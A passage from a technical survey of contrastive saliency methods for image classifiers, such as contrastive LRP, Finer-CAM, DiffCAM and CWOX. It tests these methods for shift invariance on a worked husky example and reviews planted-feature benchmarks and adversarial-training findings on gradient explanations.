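Here P₀ selects the target class, P₁ holds the shares for the original weights in the top layer, and P̄₁ holds the shares for the reversed weights. The lower layers are the same for both, so the subtraction needs only one pass through them. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for the elephant class also marked the zebra, while the contrastive map largely suppressed that area.

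The imaginary "non-elephant" does not use the weights of any rival class. Reversing the score gives the opposite class's score in a single-output classifier, but in a softmax classifier it only separates the features that raise the target's logit from those that lower it. Suppose fur, muzzle and blue eyes are the units just below the logits, and only the eyes have a negative husky weight. The husky unit then passes all its relevance to the fur and the muzzle, and the non-husky unit passes all of its relevance to the eyes. Subtracting the non-husky map from the husky map and keeping the positive part leaves 57% for the fur, 43% for the muzzle and zero for the eyes, which is the ordinary logit map without its negative values.

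Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to LRP. They had found that LRP maps were nearly identical for the three most probable classes and even for a random set of ten. Their contrastive LRP computes

R_contrast = max(0, R − R_dual)

where R is the LRP map for the target and R_dual is the map for an opposite concept. They built the opposite in two ways. The reversed-weights version follows Zhang and colleagues, and in the example it gives the same result. The all-classes version takes the target's score S and distributes it equally over the other classes, so each rival starts with S/(K − 1).

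The all-classes version uses the rivals' weights but still assigns no relevance to the eyes. The z⁺ rule gives the two dogs the same relevance pattern, with none on the eyes, and places all of the tabby's relevance on the fur. After the subtraction, relevance remains only on the muzzle.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to the equal weighting of rivals. In their small example network, penalties from two irrelevant classes cancelled the relevance of the unit that supported the target most, and the map credited the wrong input. They took the starting relevances from the derivatives of the softmax function:

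- target: p(t | x)(1 − p(t | x))
- rival s: −p(t | x) p(s | x)

A probable rival therefore loses more relevance than one with no support in the image. The initial relevance values sum to zero and are proportional to the coefficients of the weighted contrast. But the z⁺ rule then propagates them, so the map in the example again shows only the muzzle, whereas the weighted contrast puts 91% of the importance on the eyes. Iwana and colleagues also reported poor maps when the target filled the whole image or only a small part of it.

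In a ReLU network without additive constants, the basic LRP rule gives gradient times input for the weighted sum F if each class starts with its own logit multiplied by its coefficient β_k. The rule's first step divides by the same logit, which cancels it. Contrastive LRP instead starts every rival with a share of the target's score, so it does not reduce to a difference of logits even under the basic rule.

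### Heat maps based on differences

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, used a loss function to bring the foil into Grad-CAM. If the network predicts class P and the user asks about class Q, they compute the cross-entropy loss as though Q were the correct label. They then use the loss gradient at the last convolutional layer to weight the feature maps. For a softmax classifier, the loss is −log p(Q | x), with the gradient

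Σ_k p(k | x) [∇f_k − ∇f_Q]

Every term is a difference, so the gradient is shift-invariant. If the classifier is confident in P, the sum is close to ∇f_P − ∇f_Q. When Q is the malamute, the husky gets 0 for fur, −0.02 for the muzzle and 3.31 for the eyes. When Q is the tabby, it gets 0 for fur, 6.07 for the muzzle and 2.37 for the eyes. In a photograph of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the body, while the contrast with a flamingo highlighted the neck.

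The user can also set Q equal to P. The gradient then points towards features that reduce the probability of the predicted class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat that a network labelled "bull mastiff", this version marked the cat.

A more recent method, Finer-CAM, subtracts only part of the foil's logit. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, replace the Grad-CAM weight of feature map k with

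α_k^{t,s} = α_k^t − γ α_k^s

where s is a class similar to the target. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages the result over the three most similar classes. The foil needs no example image, because the classifier's own weights represent it.

The coefficients sum to 1 − γ, so Finer-CAM is shift-invariant only at γ = 1. At the default γ = 0.6, the result is 40% logit map and 60% contrast. With the malamute as the only foil, fur gets 1.18, the muzzle 0.88 and the eyes 1.93. Zhang and colleagues present γ as a way for users to choose between the object's outline and fine details, and they set the default using deletion tests. A user who sees fur in such a map cannot tell whether it comes from the contrast or from the logit map.

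Finer-CAM subtracts the weights before it discards negative values, which produces a different map from subtracting two finished heat maps. In the example, the eyes lower both dog logits, so both finished maps would be zero there, and so would their difference. Subtracting finished maps would therefore lose evidence that mainly counts against the foil.

Projection is another way to remove what two classes share. If v is the target's gradient and u is the average gradient of the foils, projection keeps the part of v at right angles to u:

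v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u

This resembles subtraction, but the amount of u it removes depends on the geometry of the two gradients. For the husky with the malamute as the only foil, the factor in brackets is 0.53. Fur then gets 1.39, the muzzle 1.04 and the eyes 1.64, compared with 0, 0 and 3.49 for the difference of logits. With the tabby as the foil, the factor is 0.04. Fur then ranks first at 2.83 even though tabbies have fur as often as huskies do, and the eyes get a negative value even though they favour husky over tabby.

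Projection is not shift-invariant either, because adding the same vector to v and u changes the angle between them. Projection can make two maps look very different without isolating the features that determine which of their classes scores higher.

### Reference images and concepts

DiffCAM replaces the foil's logit with images. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, compare the target image's average feature activations z with those of a group of reference images. If μ is the group's average and S_v describes how its members vary, the weights for the feature maps are

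w = S_v⁻¹ (z − μ)

In practice, a small constant is added to the diagonal of S_v to stabilise the inverse. A feature gets a large weight if the target image differs from the reference group in a way that is unusual within that group. The reference group can be all other classes, a set of similar classes or a single foil. It can also be the target's own class, which may show, for example, what is unusual about a badly written zero. The method also works with networks that have no classifier.

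In the example, suppose the group contains many malamutes. The features are independent, so each feature the husky has gets a weight proportional to 1/q, where q is the share of malamutes that have it. Ignoring a common scale factor, fur gets 1.05, the muzzle 1.11 and the eyes 50. If the group is tabbies instead, the muzzle gets 50 and the eyes 20.

DiffCAM does not use logits, so adding a function to them cannot affect it, but it also does not explain the classifier's decision. If 1% of malamutes and 1% of huskies in the photographs wore a red bandana, a husky with a bandana would get a weight of 100 for it, even though the bandana would have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the breeds and the classifier might ignore it. DiffCAM shows how one image differs from a group, which can be useful for finding unusual images.

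Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, return to the difference of logits but divide it among concepts instead of pixels. The concepts are ten recurring patterns of activation extracted from images of the target class. They approximate each image as a combination of these concepts in non-negative amounts u_i, then apply Integrated Gradients to f_t − f_s as a function of these amounts, with zero as the baseline. Concepts with positive scores support the target over the foil, and those with negative scores support the foil.

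In the main example, a network distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds. One concept that an ordinary explanation would count as evidence for "beagle" has a strongly negative score when the two classes are contrasted, so it favours the foxhound. Another concept is important for "beagle" in general but matters much less for this pair.

Visser and colleagues also divide each score into an effect on the target's logit and an effect on the foil's logit. This is meant to show whether a concept supports both classes, affects only one, or supports one and counts against the other. Only the total is shift-invariant. For husky against tabby, the muzzle's total is 6.09, with 2.20 from raising the husky logit and 3.89 from lowering the tabby logit. Subtracting the tabby logit from all the logits leaves the predictions unchanged, but the whole 6.09 then comes from the husky logit. The classifier's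 predictions therefore don't determine whether a concept affects one class or both.

The choice of concepts also limits the explanation. Concepts extracted from beagle images may not include features that only foxhounds have, although the absence of such a feature can decide the classification. The method can instead use concepts from the foil or from both classes.

### Contrasts between groups

When an image contains several objects, the classifier's most probable classes may describe different objects. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, includes a photograph of a cello and a guitar. The network gave cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. Among the four rivals listed, the weighted contrast would give acoustic guitar 55% of the weight and violin only 14%, although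 violin is the one that competes with cello for the same object.

CWOX, published in 2023, runs the classifier on many images and groups labels that tend to appear together among the most probable ones into confusion clusters. It then contrasts each cluster with the others, and each class with the rest of its cluster. In the photograph, the clusters are {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}. Contrasting the clusters locates the instrument, and contrasting cello with violin marks the bottom of the body as evidence for cello.

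The logit of a cluster C is

f_C(x) = log Σ_{c∈C} exp(f_c(x))

The difference between two cluster logits is the log odds of one cluster against the other, so its gradient is shift-invariant. With huskies and malamutes in one cluster, comparing that cluster with the tabby gives 0 for fur, 6.09 for the muzzle and 2.37 for the eyes. Comparing the two breeds within the cluster gives 0 for fur, 0 for the muzzle and 3.49 for the eyes. The two stages thus separate contrasts that the weighted version combines.

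CWOX subtracts finished saliency maps. If these are ordinary Grad-CAM maps of logits, they have already lost their negative values, and the husky and malamute maps in the example are identical, so subtracting one from the other leaves a blank map. Xie and colleagues also restrict the second stage to areas that support the cluster in the first. This keeps the explanation on the right object, but it can hide a deciding feature elsewhere in the image.

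### Testing the methods for shift invariance

The table shows each method's results for the same husky, first with the original logits and then with the logits' average subtracted from each, which leaves every posterior unchanged. Each entry gives the percentages of positive importance for fur, muzzle and eyes, in that order. These three features are again the units just below the logits.

| Method | Original logits | Average subtracted |
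|---|---|---|
| Husky logit alone | 57, 43, 0 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 57, 43, 0 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 57, 43, 0 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Contrastive LRP, all classes | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 1, 99 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Finer-CAM, malamute as foil, γ = 0.6 | 30, 22, 48 | 0, 22, 78 |
| Projection, malamute as foil | 34, 26, 40 | 0, 42, 58 |
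| CWOX, husky against malamute, from Grad-CAM maps | blank | 0, 0, 100 |
| Mean contrast | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Max contrast | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Weighted contrast | 0, 9, 91 | 0, 9, 91 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM, malamute as foil | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Contrastive concept importance, malamute as foil | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| DiffCAM, malamutes as reference group | 2, 2, 96 | 2, 2, 96 |

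The two LRP methods that use the rivals' weights change the most. Their starting relevances sum to zero, but the z⁺ rule keeps or discards a weight according to its sign, and subtracting the average logit changes some of the signs. (After the subtraction, the tabby has no positive weights left, so it passes on no relevance.)

A real network has many more units, and its logits may already average to roughly zero, which would make the second set of numbers more realistic. Even then, the results of the shift-sensitive methods would depend partly on the training procedure. Users of Finer-CAM, projection and the LRP methods can first subtract the average logit from every logit. The result then no longer depends on the shift, but the map is still not a pure contrast with the chosen foil. Finer-CAM, for example, would still give the muzzle 22%, although the muzzle does not distinguish a husky from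 a malamute.

### Choosing the foil

The mean, max and weighted contrasts are all shift-invariant, but they rank the muzzle and the eyes differently, so shift invariance does not determine which foil to use.

The runner-up is a natural choice when the user wants to know what almost changed the prediction, but the map leaves out every other rival. The husky map, for example, does not show that the muzzle rules out a tabby. If two rivals have nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the image can replace one foil with the other and change the map abruptly. Wang and Wang point out that the max-contrast maps for the two most probable classes are exact opposites. In one of their photographs, the weighted contrast showed that a bird's head counted towards both the most probable species and the third, but more towards the third, which the max contrast could not show.

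Comparing a class with all its rivals avoids having to choose one, but the result depends on how the rivals are weighted. With equal weights, a long list of unrelated classes can hide the one breed that is hard to rule out. Weighting by probability emphasises the rivals that matter for the image, but the combined map doesn't show which region counts against which rival. These weights also change from image to image, so maps for two husky images may not show the same comparison.

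The same loss of detail occurs when Finer-CAM averages over three foils. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM marked the neck and chest, which are also yellow in the similar species. Separate comparisons with three of those species marked the wing, the head and the back. Zhang and colleagues combine such maps to show the target class more completely, but a user who wants to know why the bird is not a particular species needs the map from that comparison alone.

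A confusion matrix records how often a classifier assigns each label to images of each class. Choosing the foil from this matrix gives all images of a class the same foil, based on the classifier's usual mistakes. This method can miss an unusual rival in a particular photograph, and an accurate classifier may make too few mistakes to give reliable counts. CWOX avoids the second problem by grouping labels that often receive high probability on the same image, even when the top label is correct. However, this also groups computer mice with keyboards, because they often appear in the same photographs.

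Semantic groups, such as "dog" or "vehicle", are easier for people to understand, but they may not match the classes that the classifier confuses. Xie and colleagues found that their network often confused screwdrivers with syringes, which are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-based hierarchy behind the ImageNet labels. Comparing dogs with everything else also hides the differences between breeds. Conversely, concepts that distinguish two breeds can also capture what the breeds share. When Visser and colleagues removed the two concepts that mattered most for distinguishing beagles from foxhounds, the network's preference for dogs over other classes also changed.

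If the user has a particular alternative class, or foil, in mind, the difference between the target's logit and the foil's gives the most direct comparison. But the foil has to be similar enough to the target to be informative. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed the contrasts between a bull mastiff and the other 999 ImageNet classes and concluded that most of them gave the same map. The map highlighted the dog's face whether the foil was a golf ball or a minibus. The contrast with a boxer, a similar breed, instead highlighted a difference in the snout.

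When the foil is very different from the target class, features typical of the target also distinguish it from the foil. Fur does not help to choose between a husky, a malamute and a tabby, but it would be strong evidence for a husky over a golf ball. A map that contrasts a husky with a golf ball can therefore look much like a map of what huskies typically have, even though the method is fully contrastive.

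## Experiments with planted features and altered training

Many features in photographs are both typical of a class and decisive for membership in it, so researchers can rarely tell which of the two a saliency map shows. They have therefore constructed images in which they know which features determine the class. They have also altered the training of networks to see how the maps change.

### The DiffROAR test

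People who read gradient maps usually assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a procedure called DiffROAR. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two new data sets. One kept only the top k% of pixels in each image, the other kept only the bottom k%, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. Finally, they trained a new network of the same design on each data set and compared the results:

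DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is needed because a network that has never seen partly blanked images may fail on them for that reason alone. A pixel that looks the same in every class does not help the new network, so the test favours maps that highlight features that distinguish the classes over maps that highlight typical features.

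The results for ordinary networks varied. A small fully connected network's scores were positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than those of a random ranking on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores of convolutional networks were negative whenever k was below about 40%. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

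Adversarial training reversed this. It trains the network on images altered, within a fixed limit, to make the network's errors as large as possible. The gradients of networks trained this way scored well on all four data sets, and a larger limit gave higher scores. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

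DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks use the same features as the original. The shape of a mask can also reveal the class, as Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) warn in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. If the largest gradients lie on the object, the gaps in the image that keeps only the bottom-ranked pixels may trace the object's outline. A negative score therefore does not prove that the gradients point to the wrong pixels.

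### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST to avoid relying on retrained networks. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block always contains the same kind of square pattern. The signal block is at the top in half of the images. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero almost never changed their predictions.

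Like fur in the husky example, the square pattern is typical of both classes but has a likelihood ratio of 1. The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. They tested this with a second data set, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. The square pattern is just as typical in this data set as in the first, so its typicality cannot explain why the gradients highlighted the null block before. In BlockMNIST-Top, however, a digit never appears at the bottom, and the networks learned to ignore that position. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit there,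 accuracy fell to about 55%.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and all the rest are zero. The sum of the first five numbers always identifies the class:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its gradient is 1 for each of these five positions and 0 for the other five, no matter which position holds the signal. The gradient separates positions that can carry the class from positions that never do, but it does not show which one carries the class in this input.

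Shah and colleagues proved that a more flexible network, with one infinitely wide hidden layer, can behave in the same way on data like this with a little noise. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges for such a network, the result is a max-margin classifier, which leaves the largest possible gap between the classes. The theorem shows that at least one max-margin classifier has a gradient of the same size at every position that can carry the signal and zero everywhere else. It does not prove that training must find this classifier, but networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern in practice.

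The simplified data also show why adversarial training can help. Shah and colleagues let the adversary change each number by up to 0.35. If the signal is 1, lowering all five numbers by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple sum gives the wrong class. A classifier can resist this attack by adding up only the part of each number that lies outside the range −0.35 to 0.35. The attack then reduces the score from 0.65 to 0.30, and the class stays correct. The gradient of this classifier is 1 at the signal and 0 at the empty positions, where small changes have no effect. The adversarially trained network in the experiment likewise highlighted only the signal.

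This classifier has a single score, which already contrasts the two classes, so shift invariance does not contribute to the leakage. The gradient also correctly describes sensitivity, because writing −1 into an empty position would cancel the signal, just as adding the missing strokes to a handwritten two could turn it into an eight. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but they worry that a user who sees a bright null block will conclude that the network relied on the square pattern.

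In the simplified data, gradient times input solves the problem because the empty positions are exactly zero. In the BlockMNIST images the null block is not empty, and five other methods also highlighted it in ordinary networks: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (which covers part of the image and measures the change in the score). The occlusion result suggests that the null block did influence the score, though rarely by enough to change the label. Putting the class information in one part of an image does not ensure that the network responds only to that part.

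### Patches generated for one class

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used the network itself to create features with a known effect. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in one patch while keeping the weights of an ImageNet classifier fixed. If F_a and F_b are the network's outputs for two classes, the patch for class a minimises a quantity such as

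−F_a(with patch) + [F_b(with patch) − F_b(without patch)]²

The first term makes the patch raise the output for class a, and the second keeps the output for class b where it was.

In the first test, the image contained two such patches, one for each class. A good map should move from one patch to the other when the explained class changes. In the second test, the image contained only the patch for class a, and the map for class b should not mark it. For the first test, the table gives the overlap between the two maps, where 1 means identical. For the second, it gives the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps concentrate on the patch. Lower is better in both columns.

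| Method | Overlap, two patches | Correlation, one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| FullGrad | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With two patches, the maps from the top three methods moved to the correct patch. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and IBA adds noise to the network's activations to find the regions the network needs. The maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) moved only slightly. FullGrad, which combines gradients and additive constants from all layers, gave almost the same map for both classes.

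When the image contained only one patch, only Grad-CAM clearly avoided highlighting it when explaining the other class. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing parts of the image may highlight the only informative feature present, even if it belongs to another class.

Applying Grad-CAM++ to the first group of layers in a residual network instead of the last raised the overlap from 0.47 to 0.98.

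The one-patch test treats the patch as irrelevant to class b because b's output does not change. But if the outputs are logits, a patch that raises a's logit without changing b's still lowers the odds of b against a. The patch is then a deciding feature for that pair, and a contrastive map for b should mark it as evidence against b. The test suits explanations of a single output, but it could penalise an accurate explanation of "why b rather than a".

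### Grids with disconnected cells

A simpler way to plant features is to combine several photographs in a grid. In the grid pointing game, each cell shows a different class, and the score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls in the cell of the explained class. A uniform map scores 25% on a two-by-two grid.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, pointed out a flaw in this score. In a grid with two breeds of dog, covering one dog lowered the class score for the other breed, because the two share many low-level features. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be accurate. In the invented example, a muzzle adds 2.20 to the husky logit even if it belongs to a malamute in the next cell. That muzzle would have zero weight in the contrast between the two logits.

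Rao and colleagues therefore built a version, DiFull, in which the other cells cannot influence the result. They passed each cell through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own final classification layer, so any attribution outside the explained cell must be wrong. They also repeated the explained class in the opposite corner to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

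Grad-CAM failed this test by marking both copies. It applies one weight per feature map at every position. The gradient at the disconnected copy is zero, but that copy activates the same feature maps, so it receives the same positive weights. LayerCAM, a variant with a separate weight for each position, did not have this problem.

Methods that multiply or integrate gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero. On the ordinary grids, where every cell can affect the output, their positive pixel-level attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it.

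Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on ordinary grids came from being applied at a late layer. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the same late layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localised the class about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, a network with eleven weight layers, blurring the pixel-level Integrated Gradients map over a wide area made it better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on a residual network. Rao and colleagues traced this difference to batch normalisation, which recentres the activations and so scrambles the signs of the contributions.

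A version with only partly separated cells gave similar results. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the same similarity in larger networks, with 19 and 152 layers.

A grid can show when a saliency method attributes a class to the wrong photograph, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot test whether the attribution within the right photograph is correct. A saliency map for "husky" that covers only the dog's fur would get a perfect score.

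### Birds, shapes and logic gates

Later benchmarks control the parts of an object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Each of the 50 species is a different combination of these parts. Many species share individual parts, so a curved beak, for example, distinguishes a species only from those with another type of beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part during a test does not produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

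To test class sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more importance to the pair that species shares. They also measured how much removing each part lowers the target's logit, and compared the resulting ranking of parts with the map's. This second measure does not compare the target with another class, so a part shared by two similar species can count as important even though it does not distinguish them.

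Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, including a vision transformer. Integrated Gradients had the best average score among the methods that work with any network. Using its absolute values slightly reduced the class-sensitivity score, and the researchers suspect that negative values help to identify regions that count against a class. Grad-CAM and gradient times input seemed to work better on convolutional networks than on the transformer. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers had the second-highest overall score. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, also performed well overall but produces the same map for every class. Most methods were more reliable at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

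Schwenke and Atzmueller used logic-gate tasks instead of pictures. Each input is a short sequence of values, and the class is the output of AND, OR or XOR gates, alone or combined. They included values that no gate uses, so a needed value should never score below these. They tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, and focused on networks with perfect accuracy. Every method missed some of the necessary information in at least some settings. Many had more trouble when several values were needed together than when one of several was enough.

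The gates also show a limit of changing one feature at a time. If both inputs to an AND gate are false, either one alone is enough to make the output false, so changing only one has no effect. A test that changes single features would find no deciding feature, although the output depends entirely on the two inputs.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally likely for all six classes, and the networks, which included a transformer, reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers used the shapes mainly to check other measures of map quality. One common measure, the drop in the class probability when only the highlighted regions remain visible, agreed least with the known answer.

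The benchmark's known answer is the whole shape, but the centres of a filled square and a filled circle look the same, and only the outline distinguishes them. A map therefore scores well for highlighting the object, including the parts that several classes share. Other recent evaluations of transformers have the same limitation. *DAVE* (2026) measures how much attribution falls inside the object's region, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scores localisation with object masks for 1,000 photographs, using 13 methods and eight networks.

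### Training networks to match the data

Srinivas and Fleuret altered the networks, rather than planting features in the images, to test whether logit gradients resemble the object because the density implied by the logits partly matches that of real images. If so, the gradients should become clearer when the match improves and worse when it weakens.

They improved the match with score matching, which trains a model so that the gradient of its log density approaches that of the data. For a classifier, the model's gradient is the logit gradient, so score matching adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the average of

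trace(∇²f_c(x)) + ½‖∇f_c(x)‖²

over the training images. The trace is the sum of the second derivatives, and making it negative gives the logit a peak at real images. The other term keeps the slope small there. To weaken the match, they trained another network to make the trace larger, up to a limit, which they called anti-score-matching. A further network had a penalty only on the size of the gradient, known as gradient-norm regularisation.

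All the networks had 18 layers and were trained on CIFAR-100. To generate samples, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and changed the pixels to increase a class's logit. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier assigned the samples to that class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated samples recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
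| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Accuracy does not determine what the logit gradients look like. The network trained with anti-score-matching classified real images better than the score-matched one, yet its own samples were rarely recognisable and its gradient maps were the noisiest. The maps resembled the objects most closely after score matching or gradient-norm regularisation.

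However, none of the samples looked realistic, and a classifier can recognise images that are not typical of their class, so the recognition rates are only indirect evidence about the density.

Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in each map with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. When each network was tested with its own gradients, the networks trained with score matching and gradient-norm regularisation kept the most accuracy, and the one trained with anti-score-matching kept the least. But some networks might lose less accuracy whichever pixels are deleted. To check this, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. The order was the same, and gradients from the score-matched and regularised networks were better than the ordinary network's own at identifying pixels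 it could lose.

This supports the idea that gradients resemble the object because they reflect the data. A map that locates the object well can help predict which pixels any accurate classifier needs, even if the map comes from a different network. A map can therefore pass the deletion test without describing how the tested network distinguishes between classes.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the density, because gradient-norm regularisation produced the most recognisable samples without explicitly training the density to match the data. Smaller and smoother gradients may account for much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also left open why ordinary training should make the density match the data even partially. They suggested that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may itself keep the gradients small.

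### Off-manifold robustness

Gradients that resemble the object are called perceptually aligned, and researchers had often observed them in adversarially trained networks. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a different explanation, off-manifold robustness. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part can be pictured as a curved surface, or manifold. Changing the shape of a dog's ear moves the image along the surface, whereas adding random noise mostly moves it off. A network is off-manifold robust if changes off the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

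For small changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. A small change u alters the output f by about u · ∇f. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change in the output is σ²‖∇f‖². The part of the noise that points off the surface contributes σ²‖∇_off f‖², where ∇_off f is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The ratio

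‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

is therefore both the off-surface share of the network's sensitivity and the off-surface share of its gradient.

A second theorem concerns the optimal classifier, which computes the true posterior. Suppose each image consists of an object s and a background d that is independent of both the class and the object. Then log p(x | c) = log p(s | c) + log p(d). The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and the posterior gradient is zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues state the result for any part of the image that is statistically independent of the class, but that condition is not enough. In the two-breed example, the wall is independent of the breed, yet the optimal classifier still uses it to correct for the light.

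Srinivas and colleagues give a reason to expect robust training to produce off-manifold robustness, though they do not prove that it does. A penalty on the size of the gradient applies equally in all directions. Reducing the gradient along the manifold makes real images harder to tell apart, which raises the classification loss, while reducing it off the manifold raises the loss only slightly. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first.

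Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with this for gradient-norm regularisation, adversarial training and training with random noise. Mild regularisation left the networks more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Stronger regularisation reduced the off-surface sensitivity but barely changed the sensitivity along the surface, and at this strength the gradients looked most like the objects. With even more regularisation, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface, accuracy fell, and the gradients looked less like the objects.

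The measure of resemblance does not separate features that are typical of a class from features that decide the class. Srinivas and colleagues had no optimal classifier, so they compared the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of ∇ log p(x | c). But ∇ log p(x | c) is the sum of the gradient of the log posterior, ∇ log p(c | x), and ∇ log p(x), which can include features that all the classes share.

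In an experiment that is more informative on this point, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor and put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Like the results on BlockMNIST, this suggests that adversarial training makes gradients concentrate on deciding features, at least when these are in a separate part of the image.

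Recent work has used the account without testing it directly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on it to justify using adversarially trained networks to generate realistic altered images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tests a related prediction about the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. In more robust networks, this set has fewer dimensions, so an image can change in fewer directions and still be accepted. This is consistent with off-manifold robustness, but it does not show that off-manifold robustness makes the gradients resemble objects.

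### From planted features to photographs

Planted features are most useful for finding definite errors. If a cell cannot affect the output, a map that marks it is wrong, however the network reasons internally. A correct map is weaker evidence for the method, which may have succeeded only because the task was easy.

In most of these tests, the deciding feature and the distractor are in different places, so a coarse map can succeed by highlighting the right block, patch or cell. A husky and a malamute have their muzzles, fur and eyes in the same places, and a coarse map may cover both the features they share and those that distinguish them. FunnyBirds comes closest to this situation, but its parts are separate objects with clear boundaries. Hesse and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests on natural images.

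Photographs also seldom contain an irrelevant part. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many diverse classes, even the background can carry information about the class. Snow behind a sled dog, for example, is evidence for its class if most of the other classes appear indoors. A benchmark that scrambles the backgrounds removes this evidence, but a network trained on it may work differently from one trained on ordinary photographs. Khakzar and colleagues avoid retraining by testing an existing network, but their patches on random noise are unlike any of its training images.

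Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training improved gradients on both BlockMNIST and real photographs, which is some evidence that the findings carry over. It is harder to establish whether feature leakage is the reason in both cases. They could test this on BlockMNIST by fixing the digit at the top, but the deciding feature in a photograph of a dog has no comparable fixed position.

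## Tests that switch the class label or delete pixels

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows which pixels a correct saliency map should mark, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They compute maps for two classes on the same image and measure how much the maps differ, or they delete the marked pixels and measure how the network's output changes. A saliency method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

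### Maps for two labels on one image

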